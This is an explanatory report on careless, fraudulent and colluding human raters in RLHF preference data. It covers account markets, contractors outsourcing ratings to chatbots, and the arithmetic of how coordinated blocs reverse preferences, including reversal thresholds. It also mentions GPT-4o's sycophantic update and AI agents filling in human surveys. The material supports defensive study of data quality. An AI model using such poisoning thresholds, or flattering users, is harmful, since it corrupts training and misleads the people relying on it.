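# Colluding and independent bad raters in human feedback pipelines

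## From ratings to a trained model, and the kinds of bad rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, which includes much of what people want from a chatbot, such as the right tone or a sensible amount of detail. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one stage of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Newer stages reward answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics, but human preferences still matter where no such check exists.

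Some raters are careless and a few are dishonest. The harm they do depends heavily on whether they act independently or together.

### One comparison, start to finish

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model writes two responses. Response A says three or four days. Response B is longer and friendlier, and says two weeks. A rater reads both and picks A. That choice is a preference label, which is a rater's report that one of two responses to the same prompt is better.

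The label then helps to train a reward model, which learns from many preference labels to give any response a score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring A to B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

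Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Only the gap between them matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to lowering this loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A 73% of the time. Our rater did pick A, so the loss on this pair is 0.31 and the next training step widens the gap slightly. If the rater had picked B, the loss would have been 1.31 and the step would have narrowed the gap. The loss doesn't depend on who gave the label or why. The formula also predicts that raters who are doing nothing wrong will pick B 27% of the time, so a single vote for B is very weak evidence that a rater is bad.

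In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes this pipeline for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers trained the reward model on labellers' rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran the reinforcement stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model applied what it had learned from the labellers, including any mistakes, to responses they had never seen.

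Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model. It relies on the fact that a language model trained to the optimum of the RLHF objective implies a score for each response. This score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO puts the implied scores into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so the prompt term cancels. DPO uses the same labels as reward-model training and makes the same assumption about raters, so it doesn't protect against bad ones.

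### Who supplies the labels

Hired contractors supply many of the ratings. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, screened them with a test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Later projects are much bigger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports using more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions to produce about 40,000 comparisons. Two vendors recruited and managed them. Other projects use labelling platforms and run more like a poll. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries labelled a median of 67 comparisons each and were told to give their own opinion instead of applying a rubric.

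Ratings also come from users, as when ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but they aren't paid to be careful, and the company cannot slip test questions into their conversations. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give a cruder signal about a single response. Public voting sites such as Arena let visitors compare two models, feed the votes into a Bradley–Terry ranking, and may share conversation data with model providers. AI-written judgments now supplement human ones, though Lambert notes that the balance between the two in the latest models is unknown.

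Often only one person judges each pair of responses. OpenAI's researchers had most InstructGPT comparisons labelled by a single contractor to save money. Three years later, *ResponseRank* (2025) still treated one label per comparison as typical. Its experiments start from MultiPref, which has four labels per pair, and draw one of the four at random to imitate normal practice. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments of each response, but in one of its four datasets most comparisons have a single labeller. HelpSteer3 is at the high end, with three to five annotators per item.

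When an item has only one label, a developer can't make the most obvious check, which is to compare it with another rater's label for the same item. The developer can still compare raters indirectly, through the reward model's predictions or the raters' records on other items.

### Sorting the bad raters

"Spammer" is the usual word for a bad rater, but researchers do not agree on what it means. *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (2024) includes people who guess at random, people who give the same answer to every task, and bots. For this report, it is more useful to ask whether the raters' errors are independent, whether the raters share a goal for the model, and whether they know what the others answered.

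| Rater | Independent errors? | Shared goal for the model? | Know the others' answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | Mostly | No | No |
| Random clicker | Yes | No | No |
| Rater who always reverses | Yes, if acting alone | No | No |
| Copying group | No | No | Yes |
| Steering group | No | Yes | Yes, or they know the plan |
| Owner of Sybil accounts | No | Depends on the owner | Yes |
| Honest raters with correlated errors | No | No | No |

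An independent bad rater is a careless, random or dishonest rater whose errors on a given item are independent of other raters' errors. This means that if we already know how error-prone each rater is, learning that one got the item wrong doesn't help us predict whether another did.

Cai and Li model carelessness by giving each user an attentiveness η. If a share p of the population would prefer response A, a user picks A with probability ½ + η(p − ½). In the rice example, p is 0.73, so a fully attentive user (η = 1) picks A 73% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and a random clicker (η = 0) 50%. Cai and Li don't consider negative values, but a rater who always reverses would have η = −1 and pick A 27% of the time, perhaps out of malice or from misreading which end of the scale means "better". Every answer from such a person is a label flip, a preference label that reports the opposite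 of the true preference. Two reversers who have never met will agree with each other far more often than with anyone else, so agreement between raters doesn't prove that they have been in contact.

The line between carelessness and ordinary human judgment is unclear. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently, so the inconsistency can't be blamed on an unreliable few. Annotators may sometimes have no settled preference that a label could get wrong.

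Colluding raters coordinate their answers. Members of a copying group want to be paid for less work and aren't trying to influence the model. Their labels may be good if the person they copy is competent, but the platform counts ten copies of one opinion as ten separate opinions. A steering group wants to change what the model learns. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that labellers have a reason to misreport if doing so pulls the final model towards their own beliefs. It also notes that the earlier work it reviews on conflicting preferences assumes truthful answers. A steering group can label honestly on ordinary topics such as rice and vote as a bloc only on the topic it cares about.

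Sybil accounts are several accounts that one person or team controls but the platform counts as separate raters. An owner who wants more pay can use them as a copying group, and an owner with an agenda can use them as a steering group without having to recruit anyone.

A simulation in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) isolates the difference between colluding and merely random raters. For each task, every spam worker draws their own random label, while the colluding workers all report the same randomly drawn label. An individual colluder is statistically identical to a spammer, so the difference appears only in a comparison of two or more workers on the same task.

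Honest raters can produce the same pattern without any contact. Lambert lists several biases common in preference data, including a preference for long answers and for flattery. If half the raters pick the two-week answer about rice because it is longer and friendlier, their errors are correlated, meaning that several raters make them on the same items, whether or not they agreed to. A shared tool can also correlate errors, because raters who ask the same chatbot will tend to repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues encouraged their annotators to search the web but forbade them to use language models. A shared employer may also affect ratings. In HelpSteer3, annotators from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, while the other vendor's ratings clustered around near-ties. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, though easier prompts could also explain it.

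Correlated feedback from honest users who had not coordinated may have damaged at least one deployed product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. The company began withdrawing the update within days. The update also included several other changes, and OpenAI says only that each may have played a part.

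Only the first of the table's three columns can be observed directly in the labels. Goals and communication have to be inferred from other evidence, such as payment records or account histories. A statistical test on labels alone can therefore show that certain raters' errors are correlated, but it cannot easily distinguish collusion from a shared bad habit.

### A minority with different values

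It will also struggle with raters who aren't wrong. Many prompts have no factual answer, and a group of raters may consistently prefer what most others reject because they hold different values. Such disagreement is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the four annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

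In the data, such a minority looks a lot like a steering group, because both are blocks of raters who agree with one another and depart from the majority on particular topics. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common spam filters on two datasets that included known spammers (19 of 123 annotators in one and 40 of 207 in the other) and found that filters that flag unusual raters often removed genuine dissenters. Most of the spammers had label patterns indistinguishable from everyone else's, and those who did stand out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average label further from the genuine annotators' average. Losing dissenters is serious if, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests, developers may want to give a minority's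 preferences extra weight on text that affects it.

In principle, mistakes can distinguish a real minority from colluders. Members of a real minority share values but misread items independently, while colluders who copy each other share mistakes too. But a group that coordinates to steer the model on a single topic and otherwise answers honestly leaves few mistakes to compare, and the labels on that topic alone may not show whether the group is colluding or a real minority.

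Information about raters' backgrounds helps, up to a point. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates a separate correct label for each subpopulation of raters, so that a consistent minority no longer counts as bad workers. On simulated data, its estimates of rater competence correlated with the truth at 0.81, against 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes one right answer per item. But NUTMEG has to know which subpopulation each rater belongs to. If the members of a steering group all claimed the same background, they would fit the model's assumptions, and it would record the answers they had agreed on as that community's sincere view. Inferring the groups from behaviour, an alternative the paper mentions, looks no safer, since colluders behave alike by design.

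### Which defences rest on independence?

Wang and colleagues clean their data by keeping the three annotations that agree most out of the three to five collected for each item. This is sensible when one of five people clicks at random, because the odd answer usually drops out. But if one person owned three of the five accounts and gave the same answer from each, the rule would keep those three labels and discard the two honest ones. It relies on agreement as evidence of truth, but agreement is good evidence only to the extent that people reached it separately.

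*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reviews robust training methods that learn from a fixed set of preference labels and finds that they too mostly address random noise rather than deliberate attacks. So we should ask how much protection any defence still gives when raters' errors are not independent, whether it tests raters, weights their ratings, sets their pay or trains the model to tolerate their errors.

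## Fraud and shared tools in paid rating work

Most of what outsiders know about cheating in commercial AI training work comes from leaked documents, former contractors and reporters who posed as customers. This evidence can show that cheating happens, but it is a poor guide to how much there is. It also seldom includes the labels themselves, so we usually have to judge from the circumstances whether the cheats acted separately or together.

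### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI sells human-labelled data to AI developers and recruits contractors through its platforms Remotasks and Outlier. Between March 2023 and April 2024, spam overran its "Bulba Experts" programme for Google, which Scale was supposed to staff with experts in the relevant fields. The magazine Inc. reported this in 2025 from internal documents and interviews, and Landymore summarises its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. In the internal documents, spam included gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were paid anyway and that some came back after Scale had caught them. A former queue manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that nobody checked whether people held the degrees that clients asked for.

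A Scale spokesperson called the story full of inaccuracies and said the company had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. How much of the spam ended up in Google's training data is therefore unknown.

The spam most likely came from many independent bad raters responding to the same weak checks. The queue manager recalled that Scale's Allocations team once "dumped 800 spammers" into the team, who then spammed every task. Scale put those 800 people in one place, and they didn't need to know each other to exploit the same badly guarded source of income. There was also enough AI-generated text that Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect it. Those submissions may be less independent if many of the spammers used the same chatbot.

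Spammers who return under new accounts start with clean records, so the platform loses what it had learned about their reliability. Scale's memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Egypt and Venezuela. Such bans are a blunt response to individual cheating, and they give honest workers in those countries a reason to want an account from somewhere else.

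In June 2025 Business Insider reviewed a second set of leaked files, 85 Google Docs totaling thousands of pages, that Scale had left open to anyone with the link. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some spreadsheets listed contractors' email addresses beside labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers", and others named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". The lists show that Scale suspected many people of cheating and was sometimes wrong about them. They don't describe the cheating or show whether any of the people listed worked together, so they aren't evidence of either colluding or independent bad raters.

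### The market in accounts

The trade in rating accounts offers better evidence of coordination. Outlier pays according to the country where a contractor lives, so an account in Spain or Canada earns far more than one in Kenya or India for similar work. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by two reporters working with the European watchdog AlgorithmWatch, describes the market that has grown out of this difference. Some people buy an account outright. In other cases the owner keeps the account, a "tasker" in a poorer country does the work, and the two split the pay.

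AlgorithmWatch reporters invented a man in Spain called Bartolome and joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people for trading accounts. The group included would-be buyers and swindlers, so its size is a poor guide to how many accounts were in use. A member the reporters call Felix wanted a Spanish account to use or possibly sell. He said he was preparing ten false accounts a day for work, which would be more than 3,600 a year. Felix is the only source for that number, and AlgorithmWatch broke off contact before the Spanish account was complete.

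There is good reason to distrust sellers' figures here. Another member, "Rehan", offered Bartolome an account for 70 dollars, took the money and then another 30 dollars, demanded 50 more, and never handed over an account. Some of the advertised accounts presumably don't exist, but an estimate of the market's size based on counting adverts would include them.

For a second test, the reporters posed as "Tudor", an account owner who would pay a tasker 40% of the earnings. One man in India tried to sell them access to an Indian account for $25. The other six people they spoke to were from Kenya. "Victor" said the owner of a Canadian account was already giving him 50%, and showed them an account he had worked on the week before. "Jonathan", a mathematics specialist in Nairobi, sent images of his work on an Italian account.

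Victor and Jonathan each broke the rules together with an account owner, but this kind of coordination doesn't corrupt a vote. If one person does all the rating on one account, the platform still gets one person's judgment, which may even be good. Victor said that other people's accounts were suspended for poor work and that his stayed open because his work was good. The platform is wrong about who he is, however. That hardly matters for a mathematics problem, but it does if a developer wants to know what Canadians prefer or uses a statistical model that sorts raters by background.

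The most important case is "Mugo". He told Tudor that he had a team of taskers in Kenya for "my outlier accounts", covering mathematics, physics, chemistry and generative AI, and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud. This too is his own claim. He was looking for business, so he had a motive to sound important, although admitting to 40 blocked accounts seems an odd way to do that. If he was telling the truth, his accounts were Sybil accounts.

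Forty accounts would equal InstructGPT's whole labelling team in number but make up 0.6% of HelpSteer3's. If a team specialises in chemistry, though, its share of the chemistry labels could be many times higher than its share of the whole dataset. Whether the team's errors are independent depends on how it works, which AlgorithmWatch did not establish. If Mugo's taskers each read the responses and made up their own minds, their errors might be nearly independent even though they had the same boss. If they shared answers, or all used one chatbot to save time, they would be a copying group.

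AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who sign up are the ones who do the work. Outlier's spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. Mugo's complaint gives this some support, as does an American student working for Outlier in Germany, who said the company had begun banning many more people. Enforcement evidently catches some of these accounts, but nobody outside the company knows what fraction.

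Business Insider found the same trade on a larger scale. Its reporters counted at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts, according to passages quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*, a digest of the story. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters contacted it. The reporters also saw internal documents showing that Scale had been fighting fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years. These documents are better evidence than sellers' claims, because a company has no reason to invent duplicate accounts in its own files. They don't show whether the duplicate accounts rated the same items, in which case one person's mistakes would count as several votes.

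### Raters who ask a chatbot

Raters can also lose their independence without a boss or a second account if they hand their work to AI. In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media published two reports on the people who review ChatGPT's answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described hundreds of contractors who read real users' conversations and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for handing the work to AI. One contractor admitted doing so and shared what appeared to be the termination letter. Another said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught", though this doesn't establish a rate. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that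 it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

The contractors who check other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. Their instructions forbid AI-detection software as unreliable. Most of these clues are in written text, such as the critique that goes with a rating. If a rater asks a chatbot which of two responses is better and clicks its choice, the rating looks like anyone else's. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about multiple-choice labelling in general and names preference ranking as a task where it matters.

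Cox gives no sign that these contractors had any arrangement with one another. Their errors can still be correlated, and a simple model that Zhang and colleagues use explains why. Each item has a true answer Y. A rater i can think hard and form a judgment X_i, or ask a chatbot and get a "cheap signal" Z_i with almost no effort. Given Y, a rater's careful judgment is independent of that rater's cheap signal. But two raters' cheap signals, Z_i and Z_j, can remain correlated given Y, because the raters may use the same chatbot or chatbots trained on similar data. So if one rater's chatbot gets an item wrong, another rater's probably does too. If a popular chatbot tends to rate long, friendly answers higher, ten raters who consult it separately could give the two-week answer about rice a clear majority.

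Raters who use different chatbots may still make the same mistakes, so their errors might not cancel out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Raters who want to avoid detection will presumably favour the most accurate chatbots, whose errors overlapped most in this evidence.

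These percentages don't carry over directly to preference labels. With only two options, models that are both wrong on an item always give the same answer, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same items. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected to happen less than once. The paper estimates that the nine judges together were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

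Honest raters may also make correlated errors if they share a tool. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective labelling tasks, and some of them saw a label suggested by an AI model, which they were free to reject. They accepted the suggestions often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. They also reported more confidence in the task, but they didn't work any faster. A platform that gives its raters an AI assistant could therefore cause correlated errors itself.

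### How common is it?

Nobody has published a rate of AI use among the people who supply preference labels to the big developers. The nearest measurements come from survey research, which draws on similar online workers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recruited 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025 for a survey about drones. They recorded what people copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who both copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. Among people who took the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8% of 50 on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. These are suspected cases, because Xu and Malkin could not be certain who had used a chatbot. Everyone on both platforms had an approval rate above 98%, so a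 high approval rate did not rule out suspected AI use.

The survey also happens to show how people can give the same answer without contact. Xu and Malkin asked whom people would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist, and six of those named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 people chose a scientist, and most named relatives, friends or performers. The six who chose Turing probably did not coordinate their answers.

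However, the 83.7% figure does not measure the share of preference labels that a chatbot would produce. Suspected AI users did worse on a simple multiple-choice comprehension question, with 67% correct against 91% for everyone else, even though every chatbot that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They guess that people used AI for the writing and then clicked through the rest with little attention. Raters also give preference labels by clicking, so if those in AI training behave the same way, their written justifications may all sound like one chatbot while their choices are close to random and therefore independent of each other.

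One countermeasure was to disable copying and pasting, which Xu and Malkin tried with another 51 Mechanical Turk workers. They estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. But 29.4% of the responses were now useless in a different way, such as "yes" in reply to an open question or "traffic jam" in reply to one about data policy. Xu and Malkin conclude that the measure doesn't guarantee better data, which is surely right for a survey. It might still be a modest gain for anyone who averages over many raters, since scattered nonsense is easier to average away than a shared mistake.

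Software that operates a web browser by itself could make raters' clicks correlated as well as their written explanations, because an agent that finishes a rating task produces both. Xu and Malkin found no sign of such agents among their participants, but in February 2026 they tested three on the same survey. Perplexity's agent completed the basic version in all ten attempts when simply told to fill it out. Claude's completed five of ten, and Google's Gemini refused every time.

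About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in the basic survey had internet addresses from closely related ranges, while none of those on Prolific did. Xu and Malkin say this may indicate coordinated participation. The pattern could come from a group of workers in one room or one person with several accounts, but it could also come from strangers who happen to use the same network service, so it is only a reason to investigate.

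Between August 2025 and March 2026, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers who run such studies for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen AI-written ones; among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed high similarity between different workers' answers, a pattern that a shared chatbot would leave. Nine respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The survey records only what researchers noticed, so it misses undetected cases and can't show what share of workers use AI.

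### Pay, or influence?

The people in these cases who ran several accounts or traded accounts did it for money. Felix wanted accounts to work on or sell, and Mugo wanted work for his team. Nothing in the reporting suggests that either cared what the models learned. None of these investigations documents a hired group that coordinated its ratings to steer a model.

The closest case is a contractor Cox also spoke to, who had worked on models for various AI companies and sometimes picked the worst response on purpose, as sabotage. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. In the terms used earlier, this contractor was both a reverser and a random clicker, who at times meant to harm the model but had no accomplices. The contractor doubted that the sabotage made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. That is probably right for someone acting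 alone, but it would not be if a large share of those people did the same and chose the same targets.

No steering group has been documented, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. Scale was looking for gibberish and duplicate accounts, OpenAI's contractors were looking for AI-written prose, and the journalists were looking for people selling access. None of them would have found a steering group that did competent work outside its chosen topic. Such a group could also hire someone who already controlled dozens of accounts, though there are no reports of this.

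## Why independent errors average out and coordinated ones do not

The number of saboteurs needed to outweigh hundreds of honest raters depends on whether the saboteurs all push ratings in the same direction.

### Shrinking a preference or reversing it

For a single comparison, let the better response be the one that most honest raters prefer, and let p be the share of honest raters who prefer it. For simplicity, suppose the platform draws the rater for each label at random from a large pool and all raters do the same amount of work, so 20% of the raters supply 20% of the labels.

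If a share s of the raters click at random, they pick the better response half the time, while everyone else picks it with probability p. It therefore wins at the rate

q = (1 − s)p + s/2 = ½ + (1 − s)(p − ½)

The second form shows that random clicking multiplies the better response's lead over one half by 1 − s, which shrinks the lead but can't make it negative. With p = 0.7 and s = 0.2, the observed rate is 0.66. The developer can solve the problem by paying for more labels, and would need about two-thirds more to be as sure of the winner as with honest raters alone.

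Suppose instead that a share α of the raters always vote against the better response. They add nothing to its count, so

q = (1 − α)p

and a 20% share brings 0.7 down to 0.56. The better response is still ahead, though the developer now needs about 13 times as many labels as with honest raters. It falls behind once α exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 28.6% when p is 0.7 but only 9.1% when p is 0.55, so close comparisons are much easier to reverse.

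Beyond the threshold, adding more labels makes the majority less likely to pick the better response. If the bloc has a 30% share and p is 0.7, the better response gets 49% of the votes on average. A majority of 101 labels would pick it about 42% of the time, and a majority of 10,001 labels only about 2%.

Reversers who act separately do less damage than a bloc, so malice alone doesn't explain the difference. Someone who forms an honest opinion and reports the opposite will still pick the better response whenever they have misjudged it, which happens with probability 1 − p. If 20% of raters do this, the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks the better response falls from 0.7 to 0.62, and they would have to outnumber everyone else to reverse the result. The bloc is stronger because its members all vote against the same response, whatever each of them thinks of it. To do that, they need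 an agreed target or a shared habit that leads them to the same one.

Training turns these rates into scores. The Bradley–Terry loss on a comparison is lowest when the predicted rate equals the observed rate q, so a reward model that fits the pair exactly gives it a score difference of ln(q/(1 − q)). In practice, a reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so it only approximates this difference.

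| Who supplies 20% of the labels | Observed rate, p = 0.7 | Score difference | Observed rate, p = 0.55 | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest raters, like the rest | 0.70 | +0.85 | 0.55 | +0.20 |
| Random clickers | 0.66 | +0.66 | 0.54 | +0.16 |
| Separate reversers | 0.62 | +0.49 | 0.53 | +0.12 |
| A bloc against the better response | 0.56 | +0.24 | 0.44 | −0.24 |

Even small score differences can matter in the finished model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the formula for an ideally trained model. Reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(score difference/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With λ = 0.1 for illustration and p = 0.55, honest labels multiply the odds of the better response by about seven, and labels that include the random clickers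 multiply them by about five. With the bloc, the odds fall to about one-eleventh of what they were.

In practice, most comparisons have only one label, so there is often no vote to count. Instead, the reward model averages across labels by learning a common pattern from many similar comparisons, such as all the questions about storing food. The same arithmetic applies roughly to each set of comparisons the model treats alike.

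### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, describes how a crowd can correct its members' errors. It applies when a group chooses between two options by majority vote and each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, independently of the others. Among groups of odd size, larger ones are then more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The theorem requires one option to be correct, but for a matter of taste, the response that most honest raters prefer can count as correct.

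A pool with some random clickers still meets Condorcet's conditions, since its average rater is right 66% of the time, above the required 50%. But secret voting doesn't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists common causes that can correlate voters' errors, such as misleading evidence, a shared way of thinking, or noise and heat in the room.

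Suppose the better response is always the accurate one, and each rater picks it with probability 0.7 on 80% of items. On the other 20%, the wrong response is longer and friendlier, and each rater is right with probability only 0.3. Each rater is then right 62% of the time overall, which is above the 50% threshold in Condorcet's jury theorem. But the majority of a very large crowd would get almost all the misleading items wrong, so adding raters can raise accuracy from 62% to no more than 80%.

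In this example, raters vote independently on any given item, but on the misleading items they don't meet the condition of being right more than half the time. If we don't know which items are misleading, the votes no longer look independent, because one rater's error suggests that the item is misleading and raises the chance that a second rater is also wrong from 38% to 45%. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence, because taking more of the shared circumstances into account makes independence more plausible but makes it less plausible that voters are competent in all of them.

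A bloc of colluding raters may deliberately make the average rater wrong more often than right on the items it targets. Someone who doesn't know which items those are will see only that certain errors tend to occur together.

### How many raters is a crowd worth?

A correlation coefficient ρ measures how strongly two raters' errors go together. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the raters always err on the same items. If n raters are equally accurate and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the variance of their average vote is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent raters. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of raters:

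n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ between raters' errors is 0.1, averaging 100 raters reduces error about as much as averaging 9 independent ones. A thousand raters are equivalent to 9.9 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than 1/ρ, which is 10. The misleading items in the last example produce a correlation of about 0.11 without any contact between raters.

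*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) relates this number to how often raters copy. In its model, each rater copies a common "opinion leader" with probability π and otherwise judges alone, and the leader is exactly as accurate as everyone else. Two raters' votes are linked only when both copy the leader, so their correlation is π². If raters copy 20% of the time, the correlation is only 0.04, yet it reduces 100 raters to the equivalent of about 20 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 means that raters copy about 32% of the time.

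The effective number measures precision, and it can be a poor guide to how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates correlated voters as a smaller number of independent ones. For 100 raters who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.1, this approximation gives the majority a 91% chance of being right, compared with more than 99.99% if the raters were independent. But if the correlation comes from copying a leader, as in Karge's model, the true figure is about 80%. With 10,000 raters it drops to 70%, the same as for the leader alone.

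The crowd gets worse because the share who copy is above the reversal threshold derived above. Whenever the leader is wrong, the 32% who copy all vote against the better response, as a steering group would. The rest are right 70% of the time, so the better response gets only 48% of the votes. Karge gives a condition on π under which a large enough crowd is still sure to be right. For two options, the condition is π < 1 − 1/(2p), which is 28.6% here.

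Nobody has directly measured the correlation between human raters in RLHF. The best measurements on preference data come from AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, on pairs of responses with known preferred answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different companies were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

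Ignoring the correlation can also lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues got a significant difference in 79% of samples when their test counted every vote as independent, and in 52% when it counted each pair of responses once. Correlation makes unanimous votes less reliable too. When the nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* all agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

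People may share fewer errors than language models do, so these correlations may not hold for human raters. The effective number of judges in a single panel also depends on what the panel is used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 AI judges were worth about two votes when each answer was scored as right or wrong. When the aim was to estimate how people's answers were distributed across the options, the same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels, depending on the task.

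### Honest raters who shift together

Working conditions could give honest raters a common bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work under prolonged stress or read distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Raters often share an employer, a schedule and a stream of content, so many of them could shift the same way at once.

If such conditions affect a fraction f of the labels and change the probability of preferring a response by δ, the observed rate becomes

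q = p + fδ

This formula also covers random clickers, with δ = ½ − p, and blocs, with δ = −p. The shift for stressed raters would be much smaller. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate it with f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, which moves the observed rate by 3 percentage points. If honest raters were evenly split, this would create a score difference of 0.12. The shift would reverse only comparisons closer than 53 to 47, but it would tilt every comparison of the affected kind in the same direction.

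The 3-point shift doesn't depend on ρ. Averaging wouldn't remove it even if the affected raters' labels were otherwise independent, because averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions. Correlation also makes the shift harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 raters give one label each and work in five groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group and none between groups. The average of their labels is then about as precise as an average from 48 independent raters. With 1,000 independent labels, the standard error on an even split would be 1.6 points, so a 3-point shift might stand out. With 48, it is 7 points, which is too large to distinguish a 3-point shift from noise.

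Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem if the same raters supplied them, because those labels would contain the same shift. The shift is still a hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had no data showing that strain changes preference labels.

### A small group in the right place

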